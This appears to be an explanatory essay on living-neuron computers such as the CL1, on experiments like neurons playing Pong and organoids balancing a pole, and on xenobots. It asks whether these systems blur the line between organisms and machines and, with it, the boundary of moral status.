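# Living neural computers, engineered organisms and the boundary of moral status

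## The question and the things it concerns

A biocomputer is a device that uses living cells to process information. The best-known ones on the market use human neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals in the brain. Some laboratories also build tiny moving machines out of living cells, with no nervous system. Because both kinds of object are alive and engineered, some writers conclude that the line between living things and machines is blurring, and with it the line between things that matter morally in their own right and things that do not.

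### A computer with neurons in it

The CL1 is a useful example. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, released the desktop unit on 2 March 2025, as Live Science reported in *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*. It costs around $35,000. Jacobs's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* describes living neurons on a chip in a sealed chamber, with a life-support system that controls the gas mixture and temperature and filters out waste. Cortical Labs says the cells live for up to six months. The same team became known in 2022 for a culture of neurons that played the video game Pong. The devices are getting larger. In August 2026, IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* reported a server rack in Singapore with 16 million human neurons.

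The neurons in a CL1 come from skin or blood donated by an adult. Technicians reprogram some of the donor's cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which are immature cells that can become any type of cell in the body. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for this method. Before it, researchers had to get immature human stem cells from embryos, according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*.

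*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, describes how the researchers turn stem cells into neurons. They block certain signalling pathways inside the cells to produce neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A second protocol yields neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. After 30 or 40 days they freeze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen. To make a chip, they thaw a vial, check that more than 90% of the cells are alive, and put about 200,000 of them on a surface coated so that neurons can grip it. A week later, a one-day dose of a drug stops any cells that are still dividing. The chip spends 60 days at body temperature, and technicians change half of the nutrient fluid three times a week while the cells grow branches and connect. Other CL1 cultures are larger. *Evaluating Encoding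 Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) reports about 800,000 neurons.

This procedure produces a flat culture, with the neurons in nearly a single layer. A neural organoid starts from the same kind of stem cell but grows in three dimensions. *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (Tanveer, Patel and colleagues, 2024), a manual for newcomers, describes one method, which uses a dish with a surface that cells cannot grip, so they stick to each other and form a ball. As the ball grows, the cells organise themselves into tissue that reproduces some features of a brain region. Each neuron has more neighbours than it would in a flat layer. But the ball has no blood vessels, and nutrients soak in only about 0.3 millimetres. Tanveer and colleagues advise growers to keep the radius below that, because otherwise the core dies. The month-old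 organoids that Undark describes, in a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, exceed this limit, with a radius of about half a millimetre.

Researchers can also fuse organoids so that their cells connect, forming an assembloid. The Johns Hopkins group has made one the size of a small blueberry out of several brain regions. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that organoids are not brains because they are too small and, more importantly, lack the architecture. The term "neural culture" covers everything from the flat layer to the organoid. A single term is useful because Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, object to the usual two-way split, since the structures vary enormously in size and cell type and lie along a continuum.

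### How a chip and a culture exchange signals

Neurons signal by firing, which sends a brief electrical discharge, called a spike, along the cell. A nearby metal contact can detect the resulting voltage change in the surrounding fluid. This change was mostly under 150 millionths of a volt in the recordings of Tanveer and colleagues. An electrode array is a chip with many such contacts. A short pulse of current through a contact can also make nearby neurons fire.

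The CL1's array has 64 electrodes, of which 60 can exchange signals with the cells, according to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*; *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) gives 59. By either count, a culture of 800,000 neurons has more than 13,000 cells per usable electrode, so the computer gets a coarse picture of their activity. For each spike, it receives the electrode number and the time. Organoids can also sit on electrodes. The company FinalSpark places four on one array, with eight electrodes for each, as Agarwal (2025) describes in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*.

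Software then closes the loop, so the neurons' activity changes the signals they receive next. In Zhou and colleagues' set-up, a simulated agent moves around a six-by-six grid in search of food that gives off a simulated smell.

1. The software works out whether the smell is strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind, and turns the answer into a pulse rate. With the ceiling at 40 pulses a second, the three rates come out at 4, 22 and 40.
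2. One group of electrodes delivers the pulses to the culture.
3. Three other regions of the chip stand for three actions: turn left, go forward, turn right. The software counts the spikes in each, allows for that region's usual background activity, and carries out the action of the busiest region.
4. If the move earned a reward, the electrodes deliver five bursts of regular pulses. If it did not, they deliver irregular ones. Then the next move begins.

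Zhou and colleagues write steps 1 to 3 as y = d(b(e(x))), where x is what the agent senses, e is the rule that turns it into pulses, b is whatever the culture does with the pulses, and d is the rule that reads an action y off the spikes. A programmer writes e, d and the feedback rule in step 4, all of which stay fixed during a trial. Nobody writes b, which changes as the living network adapts, so Zhou and colleagues attribute any learning within a trial to the cells. So in the biological computer that Cortical Labs advertises as "code deployable", the code determines what the neurons receive and how a machine interprets their spikes, but not what the neurons do in between.

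### Words for what matters

Whether anyone should care, for the cells' own sake, what happens to the cells in the box is a question about moral status. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a thing as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who kicks a parked car wrongs at most its owner. An earlier version of the entry stated explicitly that others can wrong a being with moral status and can owe it something. A moral patient is any being that has moral status, whether or not it can act morally itself. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient even though it has no duties to anyone. The moral boundary is the line between moral patients and everything else.

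Consciousness here means having any subjective experience at all. A person who is dreaming is conscious in this sense, but a person in dreamless sleep, on the usual view, is not. Valence is the good or bad feel of an experience, such as the comfort of a warm bath or the ache of a bad tooth. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that have valence. A creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient if all its experiences were like looking at a blank wall, which is hardly pleasant or unpleasant.

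The literature on biocomputers also uses "sentience" in a much weaker sense. The Pong researchers used it to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, and Brett Kagan, chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, stressed in an interview that he did not mean consciousness. The philosopher Kelly Arenson replies in *Navigating the Ethics and Ontology of Human Neuron-Microchip Biocomputers*, on the Blog of the APA, that her blood pressure monitor also responds to its "impressions" of her body. A cell culture can be sentient in this weaker sense without having any experiences that feel good or bad.

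The distinction between a ground and a marker is also important in this subject. A ground is the property that gives a thing its moral status; *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* calls it the "status-conferring property". A marker is an observable sign that people use to guess whether the ground is present. When a child cries with toothache, the pain is what matters, and the crying alerts the parent to it. The two usually occur together, but a doll may cry when someone tips it over even though it feels no pain, and an adult in pain at the dentist's may keep quiet.

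Philosophers disagree about what grounds moral status. Two common proposals are sentience and sophisticated cognitive capacities. Both come in degrees, so a theory also has to say how much is enough. Kagan and colleagues list goal-directed activity, autonomous responses and learning as functional markers worth considering in neural cultures, but warn against relying on them alone. They give the example of blindsight, in which patients respond with fairly complex behaviour to things they report no experience of seeing.

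### Six cases

Comparing six things shows where the difficulty lies. The first is an ordinary computer program, such as a spreadsheet. The second is a neuron culture on a chip, like the one in the CL1. The third is an engineered cell cluster, a tiny group of frog or human cells that researchers have shaped or grown so that it moves by itself. The others are a bee, a mouse and a person.

| | Made of living cells? | Built by someone? | Neurons, roughly |
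|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | No | Yes | None |
| Neuron culture on a chip | Yes | Yes | 200,000 to 800,000 |
| Engineered cell cluster | Yes | Yes | Usually none |
| Bee | Yes | No | 1 million |
| Mouse | Yes | No | 70 million |
| Person | Yes | No | 86 billion |

The first two columns show that the program was built and is not alive, whereas the bee, the mouse and the person are living things that nobody built. The culture and the cell cluster are both built and alive. The last column adds a complication, because a chip can carry nearly as many neurons as a bee, though without the bee's body or evolved wiring.

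### The argument

When the CL1 went on sale, Stuff (2025) presented it to readers looking for signs "that the gap between human and machine is narrowing". Cortical Labs had gone further in a 2021 article, which Arenson quotes: "An entirely new being. A fusion of silicon and neuron." Arenson argues that these devices expose the limits of familiar concepts and could "change what we think about such weighty concepts as sentience, consciousness, and human", and she wants people to ask early what the devices deserve from us. Noema's essay *The Space Of Possible Minds* raises a similar question about minds in general. It starts from the point that humans, AIs and every other intelligence on Earth obey the same physics, and asks how anyone can determine "which of our creations have true understanding, responsibility and moral worth".

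None of these writers sets the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. New technology makes it hard to sort things into living beings and machines.
2. People have drawn the moral boundary along that division.
3. So the moral boundary is blurring.

The culture and the cell cluster are the evidence for step 1. There is some reason to call a CL1 a living thing, since its cells need nutrients and die within months, and some reason to call it a machine, since it has a touchscreen and USB ports.

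Step 2 is about how people have told moral patients from other things, and it has two readings. On the first, the division has served as a marker. Animals often have feelings and the machines people grew up with did not, so asking "is it a machine?" was an easy way to guess whether something had feelings. On the second, the division is itself the ground of moral status, or part of it. This second view has defenders, and the entry *Moral patienthood* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists being natural and not having been designed by anyone for a purpose among the grounds that philosophers have proposed.

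Step 3 is also ambiguous. The modest conclusion is that a familiar marker has stopped working. Whether the culture in the box is a moral patient may be as definite as before, just as a person still has a definite temperature when the thermometer breaks, but people have lost an easy way of finding out and need another. The strong conclusion is that there is no longer a definite fact about what matters morally, at least for things like the CL1.

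Kagan and colleagues write as if only the modest conclusion were at issue. They call for measures that would help researchers infer when a system is likely to have a wide range of experiences with valence, and such measures make sense only if there is something to detect. Arenson's essay is harder to classify because she doubts both the tests and the concepts they would apply. A better test could settle the case of the CL1 if the modest conclusion is right, but if the strong one is right, someone could know everything about the cells and still have to decide where to draw the line.

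## What computers made with living neurons have done

People ask what a CL1 might deserve in large part because of reports that neurons on a chip can learn. Judging such a report requires knowing what changed when performance improved. In the grid experiment's formula, y = d(b(e(x))), the change could be in the living network, b, or in the ordinary software on either side of it, e and d. The best-known experiments differ a good deal in where the change occurred.

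### Pong

Researchers were connecting cultures of neurons to simulated worlds long before the Pong experiment of 2022. According to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Steve Potter and his colleagues let a culture steer a simulated animal, and DeMarse and colleagues used one to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) went further and claimed that cultures got better at Pong within minutes, although nobody trained the software around them. Some chips in the system, called DishBrain, carried about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others carried about a million cells grown from human stem cells.

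The game had one paddle and a ball that bounced around a simulated box. Eight electrodes carried the ball's position to the cells. The electrode that pulsed indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated its distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle. Software counted the spikes at two sets of electrodes elsewhere on the chip and scaled both counts towards the same average, because one side of a culture is often more active than the other. The paddle moved up if the first set's count was higher and down if the second's was.

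Cells in a dish can't be rewarded with food, so the researchers needed another way to make hits and misses affect the network differently. They based their method on the free energy principle, a theory associated with their co-author Karl Friston, which holds that any self-organising system tends to act in ways that make its inputs more predictable. After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the voltage, then four seconds without stimulation before the ball set off again in a random direction. If the theory is right, patterns of activity that lead to misses should die out because they make the input less predictable.

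Kagan and colleagues also allow for a simpler explanation, in which regular pulses stabilise the connections that produced the hit and random pulses disrupt the ones that produced the miss. This explanation does not require anything in the dish to prefer one outcome to the other. They call their evidence for the theory supportive but not conclusive. The scores cannot show whether a miss could feel bad to the cells.

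A session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers compared the first five with the last fifteen. They ran 399 sessions. Mouse cells controlled the paddle in 101 of them and human cells in 138. The other 160 were controls:

- 80 sessions with nutrient fluid on the chip and no cells
- 42 with live cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals
- 38 in which random noise moved the paddle

Only the mouse and human cultures improved. In the last fifteen minutes, both had longer average rallies than every control group. The t value for the change was 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. These values measure how clearly the change stood out from ordinary variation, not how well the cultures played. A rally counted as "long" if it had more than three hits in a row, which gives a better idea of the standard of play. The human cultures also began the session worse than the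 empty chips and the random noise, so part of their gain was a recovery from a poor start. The researchers suggest that the poor start could have been exploration or poor control.

A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One version replaced both kinds of pulse with silence. Another gave no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued. The cultures given no feedback did not improve, although they still received the ball's position throughout. The cultures given silent feedback did not improve significantly over the session either, but they ended up ahead of those given none. Only the full scheme of regular and random pulses produced learning. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it rules out the idea that any electrical stimulation would have had the same effect.

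The result is less solid than the session counts make it look, because the 239 sessions with neurons came from just 20 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble one another. The team did not randomise the experiments, and those running them knew which condition was which. The chip that delivers the pulses also records the spikes, so software can count its own pulses as a response. In a pilot study, chips without neurons had seemed to perform, and the researchers suspected this was why. Their first filter was unreliable, but a second, which ignored the motor regions whenever a pulse went out, worked well enough for them to go ahead.

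Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, in *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, cite a later finding that a hydrogel, a soft water-filled material with no cells, also improved when researchers wired it into a Pong task. They take this as a warning about controls. It is also a reason not to treat improvement at Pong as a sign of something mind-like.

Kagan and colleagues also found no robust improvement from one day to the next, and the cells seemed to start learning from scratch in each session. The researchers had expected this, because cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory.

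### The dispute over "sentience"

Most of the argument about the Pong paper concerned the word "sentience" in its title. The researchers used the word in its weak sense, with the added condition that the response to sensory impressions come about through adaptive internal processes. They concluded that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior".

Thirty researchers objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They contrasted the enthusiastic press coverage with "a widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" and set out to explain that reaction. Judging by the reply they received, they argued that the terms had no support, that the Pong team had oversold its work and left out earlier research, and that such misunderstandings could distort ethical debate.

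Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word "sentience" in a deflationary sense. Work on the free energy principle gives many psychological words a thin technical meaning. "Surprise" is a measure of how improbable an input was, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They intended "sentience" as another such term, and the published paper defined it. They accept that their introduction left out some earlier work, which they attribute to lack of space. They also agree that the field needs common definitions, and propose that papers include glossaries until it has them.

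The reply is persuasive about what the team intended, but less so about how the title will be understood. People often see a title without the paper's definitions, and hardly anyone outside the field reads "sentience" in a narrow technical sense. If the title said "adapt to feedback" instead of "exhibit sentience", the paper's data would be the same, but the title would no longer suggest that the cultures might be moral patients.

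Some critics also objected to the word "Pong". A blog post from The NESS (2022) argued that the game was a metaphor for the set-up, since one could draw the same inputs and outputs on a screen in hundreds of other ways. This is true, because the cells receive pulses and the ball and paddle exist for the spectators. But the cells' activity still changed in a way that made one outcome more frequent, whatever that outcome is called. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) gave a fairly balanced description, calling the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

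### Reservoir computing

In the Pong experiment, the software stayed fixed and the cells had to change. Cai and colleagues did roughly the reverse in 2023 with Brainoware, a system built around a human brain organoid. Living tissue is difficult to train, so Brainoware uses a method called reservoir computing, which instead trains the software that decodes the organoid's activity.

The method has three stages. A computer turns the input, such as a recording of speech, into a pattern of pulses. The organoid responds with activity that depends on the latest pulse and on traces left by earlier ones. Then a conventional program, the readout, multiplies the activity at each electrode by a weight and adds up the results to get an answer. In symbols, the state of the tissue is s(t) = F(s(t−1), u(t)), where u is the input and F describes how the tissue responds, and the answer is y(t) = W·s(t). Training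 adjusts only the weights W, so nobody has to adjust F or know what it is.

A pond can illustrate why this works. When someone throws stones into it, the ripples overlap, and the pattern at any moment depends on where the last few stones fell and in what order. The pond combines events from different times into a single pattern that a simple program can read. The program could learn to work out where the stones fell and in what order, without the pond itself learning anything.

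Cai and colleagues found that their organoid had the properties a reservoir needs. Its responses were not proportional to the input, and the effect of each pulse faded with time. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*, a review of such devices, reports that accuracy on a speech recognition task rose from about 51% to 78% after training. Brainoware has also predicted the course of a nonlinear equation, according to *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*.

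The organoid mixes the signals and holds a brief trace of them, and the software sorts them. In pure reservoir computing the software also does all the learning, but here stimulation altered the connections within the organoid too. Even so, 78% is a score for the organoid and the readout together. Measuring what the organoid adds would require training the same readout on the raw signal, or on the output of a nonliving reservoir, and subtracting that score. More importantly for moral status, reservoir computing would work with any material that has the right dynamics, so success at it is poor evidence that the material has a mind.

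### Balancing a pole

The strongest claim so far about learning in an organoid comes from Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They used a standard problem from control engineering, in which the controller has to push a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. Small mistakes end the attempt, so a controller is unlikely to last long by luck.

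The organoids came from mouse stem cells. The researchers recorded the activity of each organoid to locate likely neurons, then stimulated these one at a time, with 50 pulses each, to see which others responded. From this map they picked two neurons to receive the angle of the pole and two whose firing would push the cart. They chose another 5 to 12 for training. If the pole never stayed up for ten seconds in the first round, they picked different input and output neurons. Such organoids contain up to several million neurons, according to UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), but the task used only four for input and output.

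Each attempt ended when the pole tipped more than 16 degrees. Software then compared average performance over the last five attempts with the average over the last twenty. If performance was slipping, it sent a short burst of pulses to some of the training neurons. Under "adaptive" training, a reinforcement learning program picked a pair of neurons for the burst, favouring choices that had led to better results before. Under "random" training, the burst went to five neurons in a random order. A third condition had no burst. Each 15-minute cycle of attempts was followed by 45 minutes of rest.

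To count as proficient, an organoid had to keep the pole up for 20.5 seconds in its better attempts, a bar that the researchers set using the top 1% of results from a random controller. UC Santa Cruz reports that organoids met the standard in 46% of cycles with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training. The preprint of 2024 shows that this comparison is not quite fair:

| Training | Cycles | Share that reached the standard |
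|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random, alternating with other conditions | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

These four groups total 432 cycles, matching the data released with the published version, *Experimental Data and Code* (2025). The figure near 46% comes from the last row, and random training had no uninterrupted series to compare it with. The like-for-like comparison is 22.8% against 4.4%. This fivefold difference is hard to attribute to chance, although the two kinds of burst differed in length as well as in how the software chose them.

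The better balancing must have come from altered responses in the organoid, because no training signal arrived while the pole was up and the rules for reading the neurons stayed the same. But much of the know-how was outside the tissue. The reinforcement learning program kept a running score for each pair of neurons and decided which to stimulate next, and people had chosen the circuit. The goal also came from outside. Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who did not take part, makes this point in praising the study. He says the tissue has no dopamine, no body and "no goals to pursue", yet targeted feedback can still push it towards a solution. In this literature, "goal-directed learning" means that the activity moves towards a goal someone else has set.

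The improvement also disappeared after the 45-minute rest, according to UC Santa Cruz. Robbins calls it short-term learning. David Haussler, a senior member of the team, suspects that lasting improvement will require organoids with several of the brain regions that animals use for learning.

### What repeated stimulation does to an organoid

All of these set-ups depend on tissue that keeps responding to pulses day after day. Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*. They gave two human organoids ten pulses a session, 30 seconds apart, on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. To control for the effects of aging, they gave a third organoid of the same age no pulses until day 7.

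On day 7 the fresh organoid responded across about 93% of the electrode array, while the two that had been through the earlier sessions responded across about 10%. Those two still gave a fairly strong first response that day, at 37,000 spikes in one organoid against 50,000 on day 1. Their later responses faded quickly, and the same organoid's average over the ten pulses fell from about 32,000 spikes to 8,500.

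The experiment used only three organoids, one of them the control, so it is closer to a case report than to proof of a general rule. Organoids vary, and the fresh one may have been unusually active. The experiment does not contradict the learning results, because the pulses were not part of a task and gave no feedback. It matters for anyone who plans to use such tissue as a computer component, because use itself may wear the tissue down.

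Nadimi and colleagues wanted to trace how a signal spreads from neuron to neuron through the organoid, as a first step towards describing what the tissue computes. They found no such spread, because near and distant electrodes recorded activity at practically the same moment, in one burst across the whole network.

### What is running in 2026

People can buy a CL1 or rent time on living neurons over the internet through services such as Cortical Labs' Cortical Cloud and FinalSpark's Neuroplatform. According to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, these services have widened access to the technology, but many teams still lack what experiments on living neurons require, such as a wet laboratory.

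When the CL1 plays Doom, a shooting game from 1993, a conventional processor has to compute the corridors and monsters, just as one computed the ball in Pong, and software has to reduce each scene to pulses for about sixty electrodes. The neurons therefore do not "run" the game, as Jacobs's headline puts it, in the sense that a laptop does. A spectator cannot see how much of the playing the cells do. If the rules that encode the scene and decode the spikes stay fixed, better play suggests that the cells are learning. If a program also trains either rule, that program can learn to play while the cells do little more than pass along a noisy signal. Researchers can measure the cells' contribution with the test used for Pong, in which they replace the culture with random noise or an empty chip and see how much worse the play becomes.

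The electrodes limit all these machines more than the supply of neurons does.

| Set-up | Electrodes on the chip | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 26,400 | 1,024 record, 8 stimulate |
| Pole balancing | 26,400 | up to 1,024 record, up to 32 stimulate |
| Repeated stimulation | 4,096 | 26 or 29 stimulate |
| CL1 | 64 | 59 or 60, depending on the source |
| FinalSpark | 32 | 8 for each of four organoids |

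The commercial devices have far fewer contacts than the research chips. Flat chips also touch only one side of an organoid, which is shaped like a ball, so they reach only a thin layer of neurons at the surface and record nothing from the rest of the tissue.

These computers are also limited by how long their cells survive. Cortical Labs promises that the cells in a CL1 will live for up to six months, and Kagan and colleagues kept human neurons alive on their chips for more than three months. Experiments may have to be much shorter. The Pong cultures did not survive tests of more than an hour and a half, probably because activity warmed the wells and the fluid evaporated. One experiment with the Santa Cruz organoids, which stayed in incubators throughout, lasted more than 48 hours with regular rests.

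These devices differ most from ordinary computers in storage. The tissue did not reliably keep what it had learned until the next day in the Pong experiment, or through a 45-minute break in the pole experiment. Nobody can save what a culture has learned before it dies, or copy it to another culture as one would copy a trained program to another machine, because the electrodes record spikes but not the strength of each connection.

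### Scale and publicity

Using more neurons does not remove these limits. The server rack in Singapore holds 16 million, as many as twenty CL1 cultures of the larger size would. Twenty separate cultures linked by software would be twenty small networks, each with sixty or so contacts, rather than one network of 16 million neurons. The total is a fair measure of how much tissue the company can keep alive, but it is little help in judging what the tissue can do or whether any single culture has come closer to being a moral patient.

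Claims about energy have a similar weakness. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* compares the 20 watts used by a human brain with the 29.6 megawatts used by El Capitan, a supercomputer with roughly comparable estimated computing power. The comparison is a good reason to study brains, but it is weak evidence that cultured neurons are efficient. A culture of 800,000 neurons has about a hundred-thousandth of a brain's neurons and none of its architecture, and it needs pumps, heating and a conventional computer to work. The survey also names more basic obstacles: the field has no settled way to connect tissue to machines or to encode signals for it, and no common benchmarks for comparing devices.

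Complaints by outsiders such as Balci and colleagues that the publicity claims more than the results support are therefore partly justified. Haussler, who works in the field, also tried to lower expectations when his own team's success was announced. He told UC Santa Cruz that the aim is to understand the brain and treat its diseases, not to replace robot controllers and other computers with lab-grown brain tissue. Doing that "might be considered cool, but would bring up serious ethical issues", he said, especially if the tissue were human. His team used mouse organoids, but Cortical Labs sells the CL1, which contains human neurons, as a computer.

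## Whether living things can still be told from machines

The argument begins with the claim that new technology makes it hard to sort things into living beings and machines. How hard depends on which of four common tests people use. Living things maintain themselves, whereas someone else has to service a machine. They grow and can reproduce. They evolved without a designer. And they act for their own ends, while a machine does a job its maker or user gave it.

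These tests usually agree, but they could give different results long before anyone put neurons on a chip. A mule is almost always sterile and exists because a breeder wanted a pack animal, yet it heals its own cuts and looks for its own food. A candle flame is not alive, yet it vaporises the wax and draws in the air that it needs to keep burning. An engineered object can likewise pass one test and fail another, and this alone does not make any of the tests unclear.

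### Xenobots and other hard cases

Xenobots are tiny clusters of cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) presents them as a way to build machines entirely out of living tissue, which renews itself and does not pollute as plastics do. A computer designed them with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates random candidates, scores them, and replaces the worst with randomly altered copies of the survivors. Two members of the team, Bongard and Levin, describe this procedure in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021). Each candidate was a simulated cluster of skin and heart muscle cells, scored by its speed. The researchers then built the fastest designs by microsurgery, using cells from early frog embryos.

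Heart cells propel the xenobot, a cluster of frog cells. It has no nerve cells to steer it, and the researchers did not alter the frog's genes, so its speed depends on its shape and on where each kind of cell sits. Xenobots can also repair themselves, according to the review *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems*. *Biological Robots* reports that they survive in fresh water without food, as developing frog eggs do.

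Later xenobots did not need a surgeon to shape them. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes how frog skin cells separated from the embryo gather into balls that move by themselves. When researchers put loose frog cells in the water, the balls assemble some of those cells into copies of themselves. Anthrobots, a human counterpart, are made of airway cells and swim by beating the tiny hairs on their surface.

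Other robots combine living muscle with ordinary materials. In 2014, researchers at the University of Illinois built a microscopic swimmer driven by heart muscle cells from rats, according to Big Think. Two years later, a Harvard team made a robotic ray 16 millimetres long, with a rubbery body, a gold skeleton and rat muscle, and steered it with light. The neuron culture in a CL1 is a fourth hard case. Its cells are alive, but they die without their life-support box.

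### The case that the old contrast has failed

Bongard and Levin think that people who deny that living things are machines have an outdated idea of a machine. They examine eight supposed differences between living things and machines, and argue that most only reflect what engineers were once able to build. For example, a good clock is predictable, but robots trained by a computer often achieve their goal in a way nobody foresaw. Engineers could once explain a machine by taking it apart, but they can learn very little about what a large artificial neural network will do from the strength of one connection. Machines do not need a human designer either, since evolutionary algorithms can design robots and jet engines.

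Bongard and Levin also find machine-like features in living things, including something like the separation between hardware and software that organisms supposedly lack. When a flatworm regrows a lost part of its body, a pattern of voltages across its cells guides what grows back. Researchers have changed this pattern, and the worms then grew two heads although their genes were normal. Bongard and Levin compare this to editing a machine's data without touching its hardware.

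Bongard and Levin concede one real difference between living things and machines, at least for now. The parts of a living body pursue goals at many levels. A tadpole's cells, for example, keep their own chemistry steady while the organs of its face rearrange themselves into a frog's, even when they start in abnormal positions. Few machines have parts like this, but Bongard and Levin see no reason why engineers could not build them.

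They propose replacing the old line between living things and machines with several scales. One runs from evolved to designed, another measures how autonomous a system is, and a third measures how little effort it takes to change what the system does. Someone has to push a 200-kilogram block of aluminium to move it, but a signal may be enough to move a robot of the same weight, and a person may move when given a good reason.

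Their new definition of a machine covers, roughly, any system, designed or evolved, that extends or automates an agent's power to change the world and that the agent can control. They explicitly include domesticated animals, so a sheepdog counts as a machine. But the dog is still an animal and can still suffer. If "machine" is used this way, it is no longer the opposite of "living thing", and learning that something is a machine doesn't settle its moral status.

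Their other main argument concerns hybrids. Even if technology could never copy some ingredient of life, they argue, engineers could get it by putting living tissue into a device. They imagine a swarm of robots, organisms and cyborgs, and ask where anyone could draw the line between life and artifice. This argument is less convincing, because a person with an insulin pump is also a hybrid, and it is clear which part is the pump. Hybrids show that living and nonliving parts can work together closely, but a further argument is needed to show that they are the same kind of thing.

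### The case that organisms are a different kind of thing

Levin complains in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that many of his opponents never specify which machines they mean. This does not apply to the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013), who lists eleven differences between organisms and machines in *Organisms* and relates them all to one. Both have purposes, but a machine's purpose comes from outside, because what it does is useful to its maker or user, while an organism's activity serves to keep the organism itself in existence. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an air conditioner's pump benefits the air conditioner, which benefits its owner, but an elephant's heart benefits only the elephant.

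Organisms can have purposes of their own because they produce and repair their own parts. The whole therefore also shapes the parts, which does not happen in a car. Nicholson cites experiments from the 1940s on newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosomes. The more sets of chromosomes an embryo had, the larger its cells were. A kidney duct normally has three to five cells around its circumference. In embryos with extra-large cells it had only one to three, which stretched to form a duct of the usual size.

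Nicholson (2018), in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, adds an argument from physics:

1. By the second law of thermodynamics, energy that can do work tends to run down, and disorder grows.
2. An organism stays highly ordered only by constantly taking in matter rich in usable energy and giving off heat and waste.
3. A machine does not need energy to go on existing. A car that has stood in a garage all winter is still a car.
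4. So an organism has to keep working in order to exist, and a machine does not.

Nicholson argues that an animal continually rebuilds its body out of what it eats, whereas fuel passes through an engine whose frame stays the same. This is his answer to the objection that an engine takes in fuel much as an animal takes in food. He accepts that flames and whirlpools also depend on a constant flow, but organisms differ from them in storing energy, having a membrane that controls what goes in and out, and having parts with distinct roles.

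He also pointed out, three years before Bongard and Levin did it, that anyone can save the claim that organisms are machines by stretching the word "machine" until it covers whatever organisms do. His example is an author who compared the living body to a car whose pistons, brakes and chassis all contain material that burns when the driver accelerates. Such a car is so unlike a real one that knowing how real cars work no longer helps us understand the body. The same objection applies to Bongard and Levin's definition, which counts sheepdogs as machines.

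### What each side would accept as evidence

Bongard and Levin want to judge the comparison with machines by its results. They grant that living cells and tissues "are not really machines", but add that all metaphors are wrong and some are more useful than others. The comparison is useful because it leads to good experiments, and xenobots are an example. An essential difference that engineering can neither copy nor build in would count against their view, and they say that finding out whether there is one is the work of the coming decades. In *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, Levin and Watson (2025) acknowledge that many abilities of cells seem unlike anything machines do, although ordinary physical and chemical events produce them.

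Nicholson would judge a system by how it is organised inside and whether it produces and maintains itself. Successful experiments would not change his mind, because he already accepts that comparing organisms to machines is useful in research. He says this is because biologists usually study parts of organisms, and a part considered alone does resemble a machine, since it depends on something else to make and repair it. Lifelike behaviour would not persuade him either. Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck seemed to eat and digest grain, and it even influenced scientific debate about digestion. After Vaucanson's death, an inspection showed that someone had to load the droppings beforehand.

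He says outright that if engineers built something like that from scratch, he would call it an organism. This is consistent, but it makes his position hard to refute, because any machine that met his standard would stop counting as a machine. A better test is to look for things that meet the standard only partly, or for organisms that break his rules.

Nicholson writes that an organism cannot be switched off, since it exists only as long as it operates without interruption. The neurons in these computers seem to be an exception. Zhou and colleagues freeze their young neurons, which practically stops the cells' chemistry, and most are alive after thawing. Nicholson could reply that the cold only prevents the cells from decaying, and that a technician has to freeze and thaw them. Even so, a living cell can stop and start again, so the requirement of uninterrupted operation is too strong. The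 cell must still rebuild itself once it is warm.

### Whether engineering life makes it seem cheap

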